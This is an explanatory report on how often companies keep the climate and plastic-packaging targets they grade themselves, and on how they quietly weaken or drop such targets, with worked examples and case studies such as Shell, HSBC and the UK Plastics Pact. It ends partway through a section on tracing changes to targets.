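# Self-graded corporate pledges: how often they are kept, and how to judge an AI safety roadmap

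## What is a self-graded pledge, and when does it tell us anything?

A self-graded pledge is a public goal that a company sets for itself and whose outcome the same company judges. Companies make such pledges about water use, packaging, waste and, more recently, the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The practice has gone furthest on climate. Jones's *Emission Impossible*, a review of US companies' disclosures for the Conference Board, a business research group, found that 84% of S&P 500 companies reported a climate target in 2025. Dietz and Hastreiter's *Corporate Net Zero Targets* (2026) followed about 2,000 large companies, mostly in high-emitting industries, and counted 34 with a long-term net-zero commitment in 2019 and 1,276 in 2024. Most of those commitments run to around 2050, but many older and more modest climate targets have already come due. Outsiders can learn from these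 what tends to happen when a company judges its own pledge.

### The parts of a target

Suppose a furniture maker pledges that by 2030 it will cut greenhouse gas emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys to 30% below their 2020 level. It emitted 200,000 tonnes in 2020, so it must emit no more than 140,000 tonnes in 2030 to keep the pledge. An outsider can check this because the pledge has a measure (a 30% cut in tonnes of greenhouse gas), a baseline (2020), a stated coverage (operations and purchased energy, but not suppliers or customers) and a deadline (2030). A pledge with all four is a target. "We will lead our industry on sustainability" has none of them, so no result could count as a miss.

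Corporate usage is looser than that. In the IFRS Foundation's *Climate-related targets* (2026), staff of the accounting-standards body noted that its climate disclosure standard does not define "target". In their view, a plan to cut emissions by a given amount by a given year falls under the standard whether the company calls it a target, a commitment or an objective. A company with such a goal must disclose the metric, the part of the business it applies to, the period and the base period. But the main standards do not require a company to have a goal, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Technical Working Group, Subgroup 1, Meeting #13* (2026), a comparison by the body that writes widely used rules for counting emissions. Some members of an advisory committee at the FRC, the UK's accounting regulator, also complained that companies present base years, periods and coverage inconsistently.

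Baselines need updating because companies buy and sell businesses. Suppose the furniture maker sells a sawmill that emits 40,000 tonnes a year. Its reported emissions drop to 160,000 tonnes, two-thirds of the way to the goal, but the sawmill goes on emitting under its new owner. Taking the sawmill out of the 2020 figure as well corrects for this. The baseline becomes 160,000 tonnes and the target 112,000, so the company has made no progress yet. GHG Protocol's *Setting targets and tracking progress* (2026), a chapter of its rules for land-sector emissions, requires this kind of recalculation after significant mergers, sales or outsourcing.

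### Scopes, intensity and net zero

Companies usually describe a target's coverage in "scopes", a term from the GHG Protocol. Scope 1 is direct emissions from sources the company owns or controls, such as the furniture maker's boilers and lorries. Scope 2 is emissions from generating the energy it buys. Scope 3 is all other emissions in the value chain, such as those from felling the timber, other firms' deliveries, staff commuting and incinerating discarded sofas. For many companies scope 3 is the largest of the three and the hardest to measure, since suppliers and customers hold the data. Jones found that 82% of S&P 500 companies disclose scope 3 emissions but only 33% have an explicit target for reducing them.

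The furniture maker's goal is an absolute target, because it limits total emissions. An intensity target limits emissions per unit of output or revenue. If the company made a million chairs in 2020, it emitted 0.2 tonnes per chair, and a 30% intensity cut would bring that to 0.14. If it then made 1.5 million chairs in 2030, it would meet the target while emitting 210,000 tonnes, 5% more than in 2020. There is a fair case for intensity figures in a growing business, where total emissions can hide gains in efficiency. Revenue is a poor denominator, however. As Dietz and Hastreiter point out, higher prices lower emissions per euro of sales even when the company makes the same goods in the same way.

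The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) is a charity whose standards are used to check companies' targets against climate pathways. A target that passes is called a science-based target. Under the definition of net zero in SBTi's *Key Terms*, a company must cut its emissions in all three scopes to zero or to a small residual level consistent with global net-zero pathways. It must then remove from the air, and durably store, as much as it still emits. Without the first requirement, a company that emits and removes 150,000 tonnes would count as net zero just as much as one that emits and removes 10,000. The GHG Protocol therefore requires land-sector companies that set targets to set separate ones for emissions and removals, so that progress on one cannot hide failure on the other.

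### Four jobs, and who does them

Any corporate target involves four jobs: choosing the goal, measuring the result, grading it, and responding if the company fails. People inside or outside the company can do each one. For example, a legislature or the company's board can set an emissions limit, and an independent analyst or the company's sustainability staff can calculate emissions. If the company misses the target, its chief executive can lose a bonus or investors can sell their shares.

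*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, by Jiang, Kim and Lu, cites earlier research linking missed earnings targets to falling share prices, smaller bonuses and turnover among chief executives. Financial reporting has established institutions that set the rules, monitor companies and enforce compliance. Jiang, Kim and Lu argue that it remains unclear who does these things for emissions targets. In a self-graded pledge, the company chooses the goal, grades the result and usually does the measuring too. Outsiders can only respond to the result, and they depend on the company's own account to know whether a response is due.

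Several outside organisations record or assess what companies pledge and do. CDP, formerly the Carbon Disclosure Project, runs a survey in which companies report their emissions, targets and progress. Pledge trackers are outside projects that record many organisations' pledges and rate them by fixed criteria. The Transition Pathway Initiative, an investor-led project that assesses companies' climate action, chooses which companies to assess instead of waiting for volunteers.

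Validation, assurance and grading are easy to confuse. Validation happens at the start, when an outside body judges whether the furniture maker's target of a 30% cut is ambitious enough. If the company then reports emissions of 155,000 tonnes for 2030, assurance is an outside reviewer's check that it compiled that figure properly. Grading is the judgement of whether the company met its goal, which in this case it missed by 15,000 tonnes. The subtraction is simple, but somebody has to do it in public, because the company could truthfully report that it cut emissions by 22.5% under a validated target with assured data, without saying that it missed the target.

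About seven in ten S&P 500 companies had assurance for their scope 1 and 2 emissions data in 2024, but as Jones notes, a company with assured data can still be off track. Neither the SBTi nor the bodies that validate targets under its rules independently verify the emissions data, according to SBTi's *Standard & system overview* (2026). Academics who study outcomes also often start from the company's own grade. Jiang and colleagues counted a target as achieved if the company had told CDP so or had reported 100% progress. They then compared those grades with reported emissions and found that the companies that admitted failure had cut less.

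### When a pledge is cheap talk

A pledge can have every part in place and still tell an outsider nothing about what the company will do. Economists use "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker loses nothing by making or breaking, and from which a listener learns little. Whether a pledge is cheap talk depends on four quantities: the company's gain from announcing it, such as praise or better ratings (A); the cost of delivering it, after any savings (C); the loss the company suffers if outsiders notice a miss (L); and the chance that they notice (p).

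A company that stays silent gets zero. A company that announces a pledge and delivers gets A − C, so it gains only if A exceeds C. A company that announces a pledge and does nothing gets A − pL on average, so a company that doesn't intend to deliver will stay silent only if pL exceeds A.

Some invented numbers help. Let the announcement be worth €10 million and a noticed miss cost €40 million. One company can deliver for €6 million, while another would have to spend €25 million. Their payoffs, in millions of euros, are:

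| | Stay silent | Announce and deliver | Announce and bluff, p = 10% | Announce and bluff, p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery costs 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 | −10 |
| Delivery costs 25 | 0 | −15 | 6 | −10 |

If outsiders notice one miss in ten, the expected loss from bluffing is €4 million, and both companies do best by announcing a pledge and then doing nothing, even the one that could have kept its pledge at a profit. If outsiders notice half of all misses, the expected loss is €20 million. The low-cost company then announces a pledge and keeps it, while the high-cost company makes no pledge, so a pledge is evidence that the company making it has low costs.

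The switch comes at p = 25%, where pL equals A. Just below that, at p = 20%, a bluff is worth €2 million, so the low-cost company prefers to deliver, the high-cost company bluffs, and both announce. Half the promises are kept, but nobody could tell from the announcements which half, so a respectable average record does not make the next pledge informative.

Real values of p may be very low. Jiang and colleagues looked at 88 companies that failed emissions targets ending in 2020 and found media coverage of the failure for only three. If people learned of failures only through the press, p would be about 3%, and L would have to be more than 29 times A to deter a bluff. That value of p is surely too low, because investors and rating agencies can read CDP filings, but it shows how large L must be when few people check. The same study found that announcing a target brought better media sentiment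 and better environmental scores, which suggests that A is above zero. Audiences would not have rewarded the targets if they had treated them as cheap talk, which is why the researchers describe the position as closer to a "free lunch".

Self-grading affects this condition through p, because a company that measures and grades its own result has considerable influence over how visible a miss becomes. Setting the goal also lets the company influence C, since it can promise something it was going to do anyway. Keeping such a promise gives outsiders little evidence of extra effort.

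Penalties heavy enough to stop bluffers can also silence honest companies with difficult goals. The calculations above left this out because they treated any company that tries as certain to succeed. In polling that Jones reports, only 24% of corporate sustainability executives were confident across most of their goals. If the low-cost company has a 30% chance of missing its goal despite an honest attempt, and p is 50%, it faces an expected penalty of €6 million on top of its costs. Pledging would then leave it €2 million worse off than saying nothing, so it stays silent.

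### A goal as an aid to effort

A pledge may also help managers run the company, even where no outsider can punish failure. Dietz and Hastreiter draw on research by the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, which suggests that hard but attainable goals improve performance by directing attention and sustaining effort. At the furniture maker, once the chief executive has named 2030 in public, someone might have to take responsibility for the target and count emissions every year. The pledge might also give the manager who wants new boilers an argument at budget time, and colleagues would know about a miss even if no journalist did.

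There is a less flattering but still honest possibility, which Dietz and Hastreiter call rational hedging. A company may sincerely commit to an end point decades away and put off the expensive decisions until technology gets cheaper or governments make their intentions clear. For years it will look exactly like a bluffer. (The delay does harm all the same, since warming depends on cumulative emissions.)

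Their own results fall between the two extremes. After companies adopted long-term net-zero commitments, the two researchers found little evidence of large or immediate emissions cuts, but they did find improvements in some of the more demanding management practices, often starting shortly before the announcement. The companies may have been preparing to make a pledge they took seriously, or they may have pledged because they were already changing. To tell whether a company is organising work around a goal, an outsider should look for the goal's owner, budget and annual count, because the announcement alone isn't enough evidence.

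AI companies, including Anthropic, now publish safety roadmaps, which are lists of dated goals for reducing the risks of their systems. The company again chooses the goals and reports on its own progress, but this time there is no common unit like the tonne. The reader again has to work out whether a company that did not intend to meet its goals would have had any reason not to publish them.

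## How often are corporate targets met when they fall due?

Jiang and colleagues have made probably the fullest count of how corporate climate targets turn out. Of 1,041 companies with an emissions target for 2020, 633 reported meeting it, 88 reported missing it, and 320 stopped reporting on it without giving a result. The success rate is 88% among companies that gave a result and 61% among all 1,041. Which figure is closer to the true rate depends on how many of the 320 companies that stopped reporting met their targets.

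### How the researchers counted

Jiang and colleagues used CDP's annual survey, in which companies report any active emissions target, along with its type, coverage, end date and percentage completed. They selected targets that ended in 2020, ran for more than three years and covered more than 80% of the company's scope 1 or scope 2 emissions. Where a company had several targets of the same type and scope, they kept the one that covered the most emissions. They left out scope 3 emissions, over which companies have less control. The remaining companies directly emitted 2.5 billion tonnes in 2020, about 5% of the world's total, and their targets averaged a 24% cut.

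A target counted as achieved if the company's last report on it showed it complete, even if that happened before 2020. It counted as failed if the company was still reporting on it in 2021 and hadn't completed it. It counted as disappeared if the last report came before 2021 and showed the work unfinished. For example, a 2020 target would count as disappeared if a company announced it in 2016, reported progress for two years and then left it out of its 2019 answers.

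The headline numbers are counts of companies, many of which had more than one target. A company counted as a failure if any of its targets failed. If it had one achieved target and one disappeared target, it counted as a success. The 320 are therefore companies whose targets all disappeared, and the total number of disappeared targets must be higher.

The sample also leans towards diligent companies. Companies with 2020 targets had higher market values and better environmental performance than the other companies that answered CDP. The researchers excluded any company that stopped answering altogether, assuming that an outside business event was the likely cause. That is reasonable for a company bought by a competitor, but it would also remove a company that quit to avoid reporting a bad result.

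### The missing third

There are several defensible ways to turn these counts into a success rate:

| Treatment of the 320 disappeared companies | Met | Missed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 88% | 12% | – |
| Keep them in as unknown | 61% | 8% | 31% |
| Assume 63.2% of them missed | 72% | 28% | – |
| Assume all of them missed | 61% | 39% | – |

The 63.2% comes from Jiang and colleagues' check of the disappeared companies with absolute targets. These companies had dropped the target but still reported emissions, so the researchers could compare each company's 2020 emissions with its target. There were 117 such companies, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), so about 74 had missed. Their miss rate was about five times the 12% rate among companies that reported an outcome. Shirley Lu, one of the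 researchers, told the news service that selective disclosure is a problem because the companies that report may well be the ones doing better.

If the same share held for all 320, 202 of them would be hidden misses. Adding the 88 open misses gives 290, or 28% of all the companies.

The weak point is extrapolating from 117 companies to 320. The researchers couldn't grade intensity targets, because each company divides its emissions by a different measure and they had no 2020 figures for those measures. Intensity targets leave room for growth, so the companies they couldn't grade may have missed less often. The check on absolute targets compared reported 2020 emissions with the original promise, so a company could appear to have missed its target only because it had bought a competitor in the meantime.

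Without the assumption, the share of companies that missed their targets is between 16% and 35%. The low end counts the 88 open misses and the 74 hidden ones, 162 in all. The high end also counts the remaining 203 disappeared companies, as if all of them had missed. The 28% estimate falls within this range and is a fair working number, but it shouldn't be quoted as a finding.

Jiang and colleagues think some of the silent companies quietly removed a goal they were likely to miss, while others replaced it with a more ambitious one due later. On average, the silent companies had cut emissions about as much as the successful ones, although they had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. This is compatible with a 63% miss rate because the researchers counted only reductions from deliberate measures, such as energy efficiency and renewable power. A fast-growing company can make large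 reductions this way and still exceed an absolute limit on its emissions.

The researchers classed the disappeared companies as leaders or laggards by whether their cuts between 2017 and 2020 had exceeded the industry median. Outsiders can't do the same because CDP supplied the data under an agreement that prevents the researchers from naming the companies.

### Industries, countries and the pandemic

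The choice of denominator matters even more within individual industries. None of the 51 real estate companies reported a failure, so the industry's success rate is 100% of reported outcomes. But 16 of them stopped reporting on their targets, which lowers the rate to 69% of all companies. Among utilities, the rate falls from 94% of reported outcomes to 61% of all companies. Only two of 28 energy companies reported missing their targets, while 11 stopped reporting on them.

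Health care and financial companies did best, with 71% reporting success, and materials companies did worst, with 51%. Some of this gap must reflect the difficulty of the work, since a bank can cut its own emissions more easily than a steelmaker can. Materials companies also admitted failure most often, at 14%. They rank well below energy companies on admitted failures alone, but the two industries look much alike when the disappeared companies are included.

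Jiang and colleagues found no link between how ambitious a target was and whether it failed. Where the law required companies to disclose environmental information, 57% reported success, against 71% elsewhere, mainly because more of them stopped reporting on their targets. Companies under closer watch may prefer to drop a target quietly rather than admit missing it. Another possibility is that companies elsewhere report successes of lower quality, in which case even the 61% is too high.

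The pandemic also struck in the year that determined whether these targets were met. Lockdowns closed factories and emptied offices, which lowered emissions even where companies hadn't upgraded their equipment. This probably helped some companies meet absolute targets. Intensity targets could become harder to meet, because a half-empty building still needs heating, and the disruption may also have delayed planned investments. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the pandemic may have affected the outcomes but don't quantify the effect.

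The pandemic can't explain most of the silence, because only 15% of the silent companies dropped their targets in 2020 and the rest had done so earlier. If lockdowns did make absolute targets easier to meet, the 63% miss rate among these companies is even more striking.

### Behind schedule before the deadline

Researchers report much worse results for targets still in progress. In *Behind Schedule*, a 2023 study of US companies in the Russell 3000 index, Aldy, Bolton and colleagues calculated how much each company would have to cut each year, on a straight-line path, to reach its most distant CDP target. They then compared that with the actual change in its scope 1 emissions. Averaged over ten years, 72% of companies were cutting too slowly, compared with 56% over three years.

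The lower figure might mean that companies had started to speed up. But the emissions data ran from 2010 to 2020, so lockdowns may explain part of the improvement.

The average shortfall was 5.8 percentage points, higher than the median of 3.1 because a few companies were very far behind. Aldy and colleagues reasoned that an outside shock, such as a jump in energy prices, would have set most companies back by similar amounts. But the shortfalls varied widely, even within an industry, which the researchers took as a sign that many companies had promised too much. This seems to conflict with the finding that ambitious 2020 targets failed no more often than modest ones. Both can be true if overpromising means promising more than one's own business can deliver, since a 10% cut may be too much for one company while a 40% cut is comfortable for another.

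Jones applied a simpler test to the S&P 500 in 2026, checking only whether emissions had fallen between 2021 and 2025. Of the companies with a scope 1 target, 58% reported flat or rising scope 1 emissions. The share was 62% for scope 3 and 40% for scope 2, where companies can make quick progress by buying renewable electricity. Some large companies cut their direct emissions steeply over the period, including 3M (by 58%) and AT&T (by 48%). Amazon's scope 2 emissions rose 34% in 2025, and a major cause was the electricity used by its data centres.

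Jones describes these targets as "at risk" but adds that the figures don't prove a company will miss. A company that measures progress from 2015 may have made most of its cuts before 2021, and 2021 was still a quiet year for airlines and hotels, so some growth since then was to be expected. The test can also be too lenient, since a company that needed to cut its emissions by a quarter over those four years would pass with a cut of 2%.

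The furniture maker could fail both tests and still keep its pledge. It has promised to cut its emissions from 200,000 tonnes in 2020 to 140,000 in 2030, an average cut of 6,000 tonnes a year. Suppose it has emitted 190,000 tonnes every year since 2021 and will replace its boilers in 2028, saving 55,000 tonnes a year. A steady cut would bring emissions to 164,000 tonnes in 2026, so Aldy and colleagues would class the company as behind. Jones would class its emissions as flat. In 2030 it would emit 135,000 tonnes, beating its target by 5,000.

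A company with no new boilers on order would have the same record in 2026 as one that had ordered them. The two companies differ in whether anyone has approved the money for the boilers.

Aldy and colleagues consider the straight line a lenient test because economic models of whole countries usually put the cheap and easy cuts first. That argument fits a country with thousands of boilers of different ages better than it fits a company with three boilers.

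### Why the two kinds of study disagree

Lumpy investment can explain why some companies that are behind at the halfway point later succeed. But it can't fully explain why 72% of companies were behind in one study while only 12% of reported outcomes were failures in the other. The studies also differ in which targets they include and who grades them.

Jiang and colleagues studied targets due in 2020, which called for an average cut of 24% and could cover emissions from purchased electricity. Aldy and colleagues studied each company's most distant target and counted only direct emissions. A company with an easy target for 2020 and a hard one for 2040 could therefore correctly count as a success in the first study and a laggard in the second.

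Companies that meet their targets early add to the gap. If a company completes a ten-year goal in year six and sets a new one, it will be near the start of the new goal when surveyed in year eight. Slower companies will still have their old goals, so a survey of active targets overrepresents them.

The biggest difference is probably who decides what gets graded. A researcher who compares emissions with a straight line will mark a company as behind whether or not it discusses its target. In the outcome data, a company counts as "failed" only if it keeps reporting on a target it has missed. Many companies that were behind schedule presumably stopped reporting and so were not counted as failed. If the companies that stopped reporting missed their targets at the 63.2% rate, the share of all companies that missed rises from 8% to 28%.

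Utilities don't fit this account very well. Aldy and colleagues found them closer to schedule than most industries, yet more than a third of the utilities in the outcome study let their targets disappear. Many may have replaced them with newer, tougher ones, as Jiang and colleagues suspect some companies did, but the published figures don't show whether this happened.

The 2020 success rate is likely too optimistic as a guide to targets due in 2030. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that set their first targets in later years tended to have worse environmental performance beforehand. Many newer targets also cover scope 3 emissions, which the 2020 count left out. The progress figures are too pessimistic if read as forecasts, because some companies that are behind will catch up.

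### Targets that ended in 2025

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for emissions targets that ended in 2025. The count for 2020 targets did not appear until 2025. Plastic packaging offers earlier evidence, because hundreds of companies set 2025 goals under the Global Commitment, which the Ellen MacArthur Foundation, a British non-profit, launched with the UN Environment Programme in 2018. The signatories account for about 20% of the world's plastic packaging.

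The Commitment is partly self-graded. Every company in it pledged to make all its plastic packaging reusable, recyclable or compostable by 2025. For the other goals, such as using more recycled plastic and less virgin (newly made) plastic, the companies chose their own measures, according to Trellis' *Will 2025 plastic packaging commitments ring hollow*. Coca-Cola, for example, pledged 25% recycled content, and Nestlé pledged to cut virgin plastic by a third. The companies supply the data, which the foundation publishes together every year.

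Final results came out in December 2026. Among the brands and retailers in the scheme, virgin plastic use fell by 13% between 2018 and 2025 and the recycled share of plastic packaging quadrupled, according to the Ellen MacArthur Foundation's *One year in, the 2030 Plastics Agenda is in motion*. Across the whole market, virgin plastic use rose by 16%. Companies that join such schemes are probably keener than average to begin with, but these companies still deserve some credit for a gap of that size.

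Companies' 2025 targets for recycled content averaged 26%, weighted by size (S&P Global, 2025). Brands and retailers started from 4.6% in 2018 (Packaging Dive, 2025), so quadrupling that share would bring them to about 18%. They would then have achieved a little under two-thirds of the increase they had promised.

Resource's *Halfway there* (2025) put the cut in virgin plastic at 6% by 2024, so more than half of the seven-year reduction came in the last year. A rush to meet the deadline could explain this, as could the departure of companies whose plastic use was growing.

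By the end, the companies had little chance of meeting their shared goal of 100% reusable, recyclable or compostable packaging. Surfers Against Sewage's *The Ellen MacArthur Foundation 2025 Progress Report Explained*, a campaign group's reading of the 2024 data, put the technically recyclable share at around 85%, up from 83% the year before. Reusable packaging remained at 1.2%. At least in this case, being behind schedule three years before the deadline was a good guide to the result. In 2022 the foundation warned that most organisations would "almost certainly" miss the 100% goal, as Recycling Today reported at the time.

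Individual companies' results varied widely. Unilever reached its goal of 25% recycled plastic by 2025, according to a Recycling Today article citing the company's annual report, but Surfers Against Sewage had judged it off track for a 50% cut in virgin plastic. SC Johnson had cut virgin plastic by 33% by 2024. Coca-Cola and Mars were using more virgin plastic. The foundation's announcement of the final results gives group totals but not the number of companies that met their own targets, so it gives no success rate to compare with the 61% for emissions.

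A British scheme comes closer to a clean verdict, because its members shared all four of its goals for 2025. The UK Plastics Pact was a voluntary agreement run by WRAP, an environmental charity, and the House of Lords Library sets out what it promised. The Grocer, a trade magazine, reported that the members had missed three of the four:

| Goal for 2025 | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate problematic single-use packaging | 100% | 99.8% |
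| Make packaging reusable, recyclable or compostable | 100% | 70% |
| Recycle or compost packaging in practice | 70% | 59% |
| Average recycled content | 30% | 26% |

These numbers may still change slightly, because WRAP's November 2025 report was its second-to-last on the pact, according to REA's *The UK Packaging Pact*. A pass-or-fail count also treats the recycled-content and recyclability goals as equal misses, although the members fell short by 4 percentage points on the first and 30 on the second.

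The group met one plastics goal in four, far below the 88% success rate that companies reported for emissions targets. The plastics goals were harder in some respects, because a goal of 100% leaves no margin and the recycling rate depends on local councils and sorting plants as well as supermarkets. But the reporting rules also differed. The goals belonged to the whole group, so no single company could improve the record by dropping one from its next report. This fits the evidence on emissions, where researchers found that misses were far more common once they looked at the targets companies had stopped mentioning.

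Such a count may be harder to make for 2030. The British pact's successor has no specific targets for reducing packaging, according to The Grocer. *EMF evolves its approach to collective plastic reduction* (Rachal, 2026) explains that cutting virgin plastic is the main aim for brands and retailers in the next phase of the Global Commitment, but that each company sets its own goals and reports on them individually. Anyone who wants an overall success rate will have to list those goals now, before the companies start reporting results.

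## How do companies change or drop targets without notice?

A company that expects to miss a target can alter it before the deadline, and then it may have no miss to report. Some of the 320 companies whose 2020 emissions targets disappeared did this. Such a change is a quiet revision if it is material and the company announces it less prominently than it announced the target. Tatlow (2026), in *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target*, described six changes from the database of the Net Zero Tracker, a research consortium that records the climate pledges of more than 4,000 governments and companies:

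| Company | Old target | New target | Where the change appeared | Company's wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Cut net carbon intensity 20% by 2030 and 45% by 2035 | 15–20% by 2030, nothing for 2035 | Small print on page 49 of a report | – |
| Tractor Supply | Carbon emission goals | None | Last item in a five-point list | "Withdraw" |
| UBS | Deadline of 2025 | Deadline of 2035 | Page 44 of a report | "Replaced" |
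| Wells Fargo | Scope 3 targets | None for scope 3 | Dropdown on a web page | "Discontinued", "adjusting" |
| HSBC | Net zero by 2030 in operations, travel and supply chain | 40% cut by 2030, net zero by 2050 | Web page | "Revisited" |
| Volvo | 75% cut by 2030 | 65–75% cut by 2030 | Press release | "Adjustment" |

### What companies change

The easiest way to drop a target is to leave it out of the next report. In 2017 Finnair, Finland's national airline, promised to cut its carbon intensity by about 17% between 2013 and 2020. Columbia News Service found that when 2020 came, the airline's financial statements did not mention the target. Finnair had instead set two others, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045. These were more ambitious, so calling this a retreat would be unfair, but readers of the statements still couldn't tell whether Finnair had met its 2020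 target.

*What GHG Target Regressions in the U.S. Mean for Investors* (2026) describes "a handful" of US companies that revised or removed greenhouse gas targets. It comes from Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors that presses large emitters to cut their emissions. In many cases, the companies left the targets out of their latest disclosures without clearly explaining why. The coalition doesn't name the companies or give an exact count, so this is better evidence that the practice exists than of how common it is.

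Companies can also replace a target with a weaker one. Unilever had planned to halve its use of virgin plastic by 2025 but changed the goal to a 30% cut by 2026, according to DevelopmentAid's *Corporate climate scorecard 2025*. A 30% cut would meet the new target but fall 20 percentage points short of the old one.

UBS changed only the deadline of its target, from 2025 to 2035, and some of the executives responsible may have left by then. HSBC changed both the level and the date. Its target is now to cut emissions from its operations, travel and suppliers by 40% from the base year by 2030, and it has until 2050 to reach net zero.

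Wells Fargo narrowed what its emissions targets cover. A bank's scope 3 emissions include those of the businesses it lends to, which usually far exceed the emissions from its own offices. A bank that drops only its scope 3 targets therefore gives up most of what it promised.

Volvo and Shell each replaced a single target with a range that had the old target at the top. This lowered the targets, because a company meets a range by reaching the bottom of it. Shell, for example, had a short-term target to cut its net carbon intensity (emissions per unit of energy sold) by 6–8% from its 2016 level, and it correctly counted the target as achieved after a 6.3% cut. Its 2030 target changed from 20% to 15–20%, so a 15% cut is now enough. Volvo's old 2030 target allowed 25% of baseline emissions, and its new one allows up to 35%, which is 40% more.

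A change of measure is harder to judge because the old and new goals have no common unit. Nestlé had pledged to use only recyclable or reusable packaging by 2025. DevelopmentAid reports that the company now promises to have most of its plastic "designed for recycling". The change is partly reasonable, since a food company controls the design of its wrappers but doesn't run the sorting plants. But Nestlé could keep the new promise with wrappers that no local plant will accept.

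### How quiet were these changes?

Shell's press release opened with its goal of halving emissions from its operations by 2030, of which it had achieved more than 60%, and a new ambition to cut emissions from customers' use of its oil products. The progress was real, but the opening didn't mention that other targets had become weaker. *Shell waters down its 2030 carbon reduction target* (Fortune, 2024) and *Shell abandons 2035 emissions target and weakens 2030 goal* (Gabbatiss, 2024) both covered the weaker targets on the day Shell published its strategy. Tatlow credits Shell with printing the previous targets for comparison.

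Shell, too, gave a reason for dropping its 2035 target, citing "uncertainty in the pace of change in the energy transition". S&P Global reported that Shell also expected its electricity sales to grow less by 2030 than it had planned. Low-carbon electricity lowers the average emissions per unit of energy a company sells, so slower growth in those sales makes an intensity target harder to meet.

Tractor Supply, a US retailer of rural lifestyle products, was also fairly open about withdrawing its carbon emissions goals. Tatlow gives a news report as the place of disclosure, but Bloomberg (2024) reported that the company had posted the statement on its own website after weeks of online attacks on its policies. The other items in the statement, summarised in Chain Store Age's *Tractor Supply eliminates DEI roles, withdraws carbon emissions goals*, were mostly about diversity programmes and community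 giving, so an analyst looking for climate news could easily have skipped the statement.

Volvo issued a press release, so Tatlow's complaint about Volvo concerns the mild wording. The changes at UBS, Wells Fargo and HSBC are better examples of quiet revision, because readers could notice them only if they opened a particular page and already knew what used to be on it.

### Recalibration, reset or retreat

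Companies sometimes have good reasons to change a target. Jones, who advises companies on the subject, distinguishes three types of change. In a technical recalibration, a company updates the baseline, the boundary or the calculation method but keeps the same ambition. In a feasibility reset, it changes the level, coverage, deadline or route because its original assumptions no longer hold. In a strategic retreat, it lowers its ambition or removes the target without a credible plan to replace it.

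Companies will prefer the first label to the last, so an outsider should work out the type of change independently. One way is to convert the old and new targets into the same unit, usually the tonnes each would allow in the original deadline year. If the two figures match when calculated with the same method and boundary, the change is technical. If the new target allows more, the company has lowered its ambition for that year, and the outsider should check what it offers instead. Jones expects a company making a feasibility reset to explain what changed, what remains in place, and how it will fund and govern the new route.

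By this standard, Shell's 2030 change looks like a feasibility reset, since the company named the assumptions that had failed and kept its 2050 goal. Its 2035 decision is closer to a retreat, because the intensity targets that S&P Global lists jump from 2030 to 2050, leaving twenty years without a figure to check. Tractor Supply's decision was plainly a retreat. Its stated reason was that it had disappointed customers, which has nothing to do with whether it could cut its emissions, and its promise to focus on land and water conservation doesn't replace an emissions goal.

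Companies are most likely to cite cost when they change or delay a target. In polling that Jones reports, 55% of executives said capital allocation, cost or return on investment was likely to make their company significantly adjust or delay its targets. Citing cost doesn't by itself show which type of change the company has made, so an outsider should check whether anyone has approved the money for the delayed work, as with a company that is behind schedule.

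Some investors make a similar distinction between adjusting a target and dropping it. Katie Carter, who directs faith-based investing at Presbyterian Life & Witness, told Climate Action 100+ that an investor could reasonably expect a company to adjust its target as energy demand rises and policies shift. Carter saw removing the target completely as a missed opportunity that raises questions about how the company manages risk.

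### When a new baseline turns a miss into a success

Technical recalibrations deserve as much attention as the other two types, because a company can use them to change the result without changing the headline percentage. The furniture maker promised to cut its emissions by 30%, from 200,000 tonnes in 2020 to 140,000 in 2030. In 2027 it buys a chipboard mill. In 2030 the original business emits 135,000 tonnes and the mill emits 25,000. The total is 160,000 tonnes, which is 20,000 over the original limit.

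But the mill emitted 40,000 tonnes in 2020 under its previous owner. Adding these raises the baseline to 240,000 tonnes and the limit to 168,000, so the company has met its target with 8,000 tonnes to spare. This recalculation is legitimate because the original business cut its emissions by 32.5% and would have kept the pledge if the company had never bought the mill. Under the GHG Protocol's rules, a company adds a purchased mill's emissions to its baseline, just as it removes those of a sawmill it sells.

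Now suppose the company never buys a mill and emits 155,000 tonnes in 2030, missing its target by 15,000. Its staff then discover that they have been using the wrong factor to convert fuel into emissions, and that the 2020 figure should have been 225,000 tonnes. The limit rises to 157,500 tonnes, and the company appears to have met its target. But if the error affected both years equally, 2030 emissions were actually 174,375 tonnes, so the cut is still 22.5% and the company still missed its target.

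| Calculation | 2020 baseline | 2030 limit | 2030 emissions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill missing from the baseline | 200,000 | 140,000 | 160,000 | Missed |
| Mill added to the baseline | 240,000 | 168,000 | 160,000 | Met |
| Error corrected for 2020 only | 225,000 | 157,500 | 155,000 | Met |
| Error corrected for both years | 225,000 | 157,500 | 174,375 | Missed |

A company has good reason to recalculate its baseline when it buys or sells a business, finds an error or adopts a better method, provided that it treats every year the same way. Growth doesn't justify recalculating. If the furniture maker builds a new factory, its baseline stays the same because that factory emitted nothing in 2020. A company with good reason to recalculate should do so even when the change makes its record look worse. Outsiders can't easily check whether it does, so it helps if the company publishes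 its rule for recalculating before the results come in.

Even a proper recalculation can hide a company's failure to cut its original business's emissions enough. If the original business had emitted 143,000 tonnes in 2030, it would have missed its own limit by 3,000. Adding the mill's 25,000 tonnes would have brought the total to 168,000, which exactly meets the combined target. If the mill's previous owner had made all of the mill's cuts before the sale, as it might have, the furniture maker would have met the target because of cuts it didn't make. An outsider can spot this only if the company reports the two businesses separately.

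Real disputes over method can involve much bigger numbers than these. According to *The trillion-dollar question behind corporate net-zero pledges* (2026), from the international research institute IIASA, accounting flexibility alone can make a company's reported emissions vary by about a factor of two. Jones gives the example of eBay, where new emission factors for transport changed the path of its scope 3 emissions. The company had to choose between using up-to-date assumptions and keeping its figures comparable with earlier years. Jones recommends publishing a bridge from the old metric to the new one. For the furniture maker, this would be a line showing the old baseline of 200,000 tonnes, the 40,000 added for the mill, and the new total.

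### How to find a change

An outsider first needs a copy of the original promise. HSBC and Wells Fargo made their changes on web pages, which a company can overwrite at any time, so it helps to save the page on the day of the announcement or look for an old version in a public web archive. Past annual reports are easier to find because companies usually leave each year's edition online as a separate file.

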